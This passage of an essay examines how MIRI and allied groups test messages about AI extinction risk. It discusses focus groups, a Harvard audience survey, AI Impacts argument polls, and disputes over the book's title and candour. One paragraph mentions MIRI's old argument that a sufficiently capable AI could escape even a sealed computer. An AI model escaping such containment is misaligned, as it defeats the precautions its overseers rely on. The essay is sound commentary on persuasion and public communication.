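MIRI has since decided to do more testing. In its December 2025 appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) said it needed someone to measure which communications and arguments were working. In the same appeal, it repeated the book's claim that everyone will die and said, "We are not exaggerating for effect."

In the job advertisement, MIRI went further and sought an analyst who would run message tests, or collaborate with organisations already running them, and study MIRI's output for "stickiness, virality, and lossiness". "Lossiness" presumably means how much of an idea disappears as people pass it on. In a shorter announcement, MIRI (2025) imagined a staff meeting where somebody reports on one of the public's "Key Confusions" about AI. In this scenario, the team has tried half a dozen metaphors for the confusion and kept the one that "seems to click with people best".

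As of early November 2026, MIRI doesn't appear to have announced any change to its rules, and none of them forbids testing. Six metaphors can all be honest, and a writer who has to choose one may as well test which ones people understand. Measuring virality is more worrying, because people share what amuses or outrages them. A group that selected messages for sharing would have to rely heavily on its other rules to keep those messages honest.

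MIRI named Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies and publicises the risks of AI agents, as a possible partner. Palisade's *Help keep AI under human control* reports that the group helped Soares prepare for interviews about the book. The group also found test audiences for drafts of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Its staff say they held about 65 sessions in 2025 in which they paid small groups, many of them college students, to listen to an explanation of AI risk. They noted what people misunderstood, revised the explanation and tried again with a new group. Participants could interrupt or object at any point, so the sessions were a better way to listen to people than a survey panel. But Palisade had decided on its conclusion in advance, and participants' own questions determined what was discussed in only about three sessions.

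Whether "click" means understanding or agreement depends on what MIRI counts as a confusion. A reader might think AI companies tell their programs exactly what to want. That is a mistake about how the technology works, and people who disagree about the danger could still agree that it is wrong. Another reader might think AI trained on human writing will probably pick up human values. MIRI's staff think this is badly wrong, but some of the book's critics believe it. If a metaphor changes this reader's mind, the reader has been persuaded on a disputed question, and calling that a cleared-up confusion would repeat FrameWorks' mistake from the other side.

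### What an hour of plain argument did at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. The event began with a 13-minute talk by Soares. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

The audience's average estimate of the risk rose by about six points, but newcomers moved much further than people who already knew the arguments.

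| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The last row reflects two people changing their minds, so it shows little about experts. The other rows show a clearer trend. Familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event, but afterwards those who knew less tended to give higher estimates.

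Newcomers may have changed their estimates the most because the arguments were new to them. But newcomers are also the least able to spot what a speaker has left out, so a bad argument could produce the same pattern. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of genuine learning. Newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence of learning, because people can feel surer after an hour with a fluent speaker for other reasons.

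The survey had no question that tested what people had understood. A question such as "What is the best reason to doubt the speaker's conclusion?" would have shown whether the newcomers had followed both sides of the conversation. The survey also had the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after design, and 40 of the 129 people who answered the first set of questions didn't answer the second.

Nearly everyone in this self-selected audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who agreed rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. By then Soares had been through the focus groups, the interview practice and months of publicity, so the result does not show the effect of an unpolished argument.

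### What happened when readers saw the other side

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried much shorter arguments on people with less interest in the subject. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes its four small polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again.

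The arguments had been written for a reference website, which listed counterarguments under each. One argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was that people with much more power might choose futures that others would find catastrophic. The counterarguments were that human values may be fairly similar, and that the same worry applies to anything that gives people power.

In the first poll, which included the counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. This surprised the researchers, particularly because people who lowered their estimates often said they found the argument fairly compelling. They cut the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people, in which 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

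Even that small rise is uncertain. If the arguments had no effect and people were equally likely to change their estimates in either direction, a gap as large as 20% against 15% would occur about one time in fifteen. The researchers also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It did badly at raising estimates, but two of the real arguments did worse. With about 45 people per argument, most of the ranking could be due to chance.

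The argument from expert opinion performed worst, which seems to count against Soares's advice to speak with authority, but a commenter offered a good explanation. According to the text, experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", while the median reader had started at 11%. Readers who lowered their estimates after reading this were moving towards the experts, as the argument gave them reason to do, but a campaign looking only at lift would have counted the argument as a failure.

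The reversal in the first poll is more awkward for anyone who hopes plain argument is enough, because these arguments apparently stopped working once people saw the other side. The evidence is thin, since AI Impacts compared separate polls and didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments. The format may also have favored the counterarguments, because they came last. At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection as Kestin raised it, and estimates rose. Another commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would help show whether people were weighing the reasons or following whichever side they saw last.

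### How a plain statement can mislead

In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee complained that people often mistake its illustrations for predictions. MIRI once argued that a sufficiently capable AI could escape even from a sealed computer that only a few trusted people could talk to. AI companies then connected their systems to the internet, and some critics said MIRI had wrongly predicted that AIs would be kept on sealed computers. MIRI had only meant that even the strictest precautions wouldn't be enough.

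The book's title may cause a similar problem, because it leaves out a condition. The full claim is about superintelligence built with methods and knowledge like today's. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is sympathetic to that claim but says that Yudkowsky and Soares also often state or imply it without the condition. The condition matters because MIRI says, in a footnote to its strategy, that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic and that it wants humanity to build it once people know how to do so safely. Someone who has seen only the title would probably guess the opposite. MIRI could find out by asking 200 people what they think Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would test its candour better than measuring how concerned people are.

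A second complaint is that the title sounds more certain than anyone has a right to be. One LessWrong commenter thought it would be more reasonable, and more effective, to say that making such AI safe *might* be very hard and that nobody should build it without strong evidence that it is safe. MIRI's defenders reply that its leaders really are confident, so a hedge would misreport what they think. *Would it have been better to use a title* considers a milder title, such as "everyone loses", which more of MIRI's allies could have supported. But it also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares had already spent about eight years toning themselves down on other people's advice, and that from their point of view this had gone badly. It adds that a group can't earn a reputation for candour if people sense it adjusting its beliefs to suit them.

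This defence answers the charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't address what readers learn about the state of the evidence. "Everyone dies" accurately states what two people believe, but a reader who knows nothing about the field may take it for the settled view of experts. MIRI could correct that without softening its claim by saying: "We are nearly certain of this. Most AI researchers think it is much less likely, and here is why we think they are wrong." MIRI's rule wouldn't allow a campaigner who puts the risk at 10% to use the same title, because she would be exaggerating.

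One critic in the comments on the fundraiser accused MIRI's defenders of switching between claims. The critic said that under questioning they argue that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, which many people accept, while the book says that it would kill everybody on Earth. The employee replied that the two positions don't conflict. That is correct, but a reader persuaded of the first needs a further argument to accept the second.

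### Whether it is better not to test

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum were arguing about focus groups well before MIRI advertised for an analyst. One wanted people who worry about AI to work with marketing companies, or develop the skill themselves, so that they could check the assumptions behind their public relations. Another was sceptical, and thought the audience that mattered was fairly clever and would say directly, in long posts and conversations, when an argument failed. This user also thought that government departments and think tanks would each respond to different things, and that you would learn what those were faster by working with them than by testing slogans on the general public.

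The sceptic has a point about officials. A survey panel's ranking of messages is weak evidence of what would convince a dozen people on a Senate committee, and an adviser who objects gives you a reason you can answer. But MIRI also wants to reach the public, and readers who are confused or bored don't usually write in to say so. *Messages, frames and messengers* (2026) proposes a shared body for AI safety like Climate Outreach, a British organisation that turns audience research into free advice on messages. A group that dislikes testing could then at least see what others had found.

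Another argument against testing concerns respect for the listener. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* liked Soares's examples of plain speech because they put the listener under no pressure to agree. A speaker who says "we can all agree" presumes the listener's agreement. Testing doesn't require such phrases, but a group that keeps whatever scores best may end up using them.

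Without tests, people tend to read events as confirming what they already thought. SB 1047 was a California bill that would have made AI companies file safety reports. Soares advised its drafters to say much more openly that AI could cause extinction. They didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that it was already slightly too controversial. Soares concedes that the episode doesn't show which of them was right.

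He offers the praise for his book as better evidence that bluntness works. He and his colleagues approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also reports that most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment, and that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied. Five out of seven is impressive for a book with that title, but there was no comparison group of officials who were shown a milder book. Giving congressional staff either a blunt or a cautious short briefing at random would provide more direct evidence on the disagreement over SB 1047.

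Extinction messages rank low in surveys, which suggests that MIRI could lose support by being frank. How much this matters depends on whether anything short of a halt would help. MIRI believes that nothing less will prevent disaster, so it thinks it loses very little by putting off people who would have backed a modest safety law. Someone who thinks that government testing would cut the risk by a third should see that as a serious loss. Message tests can't settle this disagreement about AI, because they only measure how audiences respond. They could show MIRI how to explain a halt so that more people understand it, but under its own rules MIRI would have to keep asking for one even if every panel preferred something milder.
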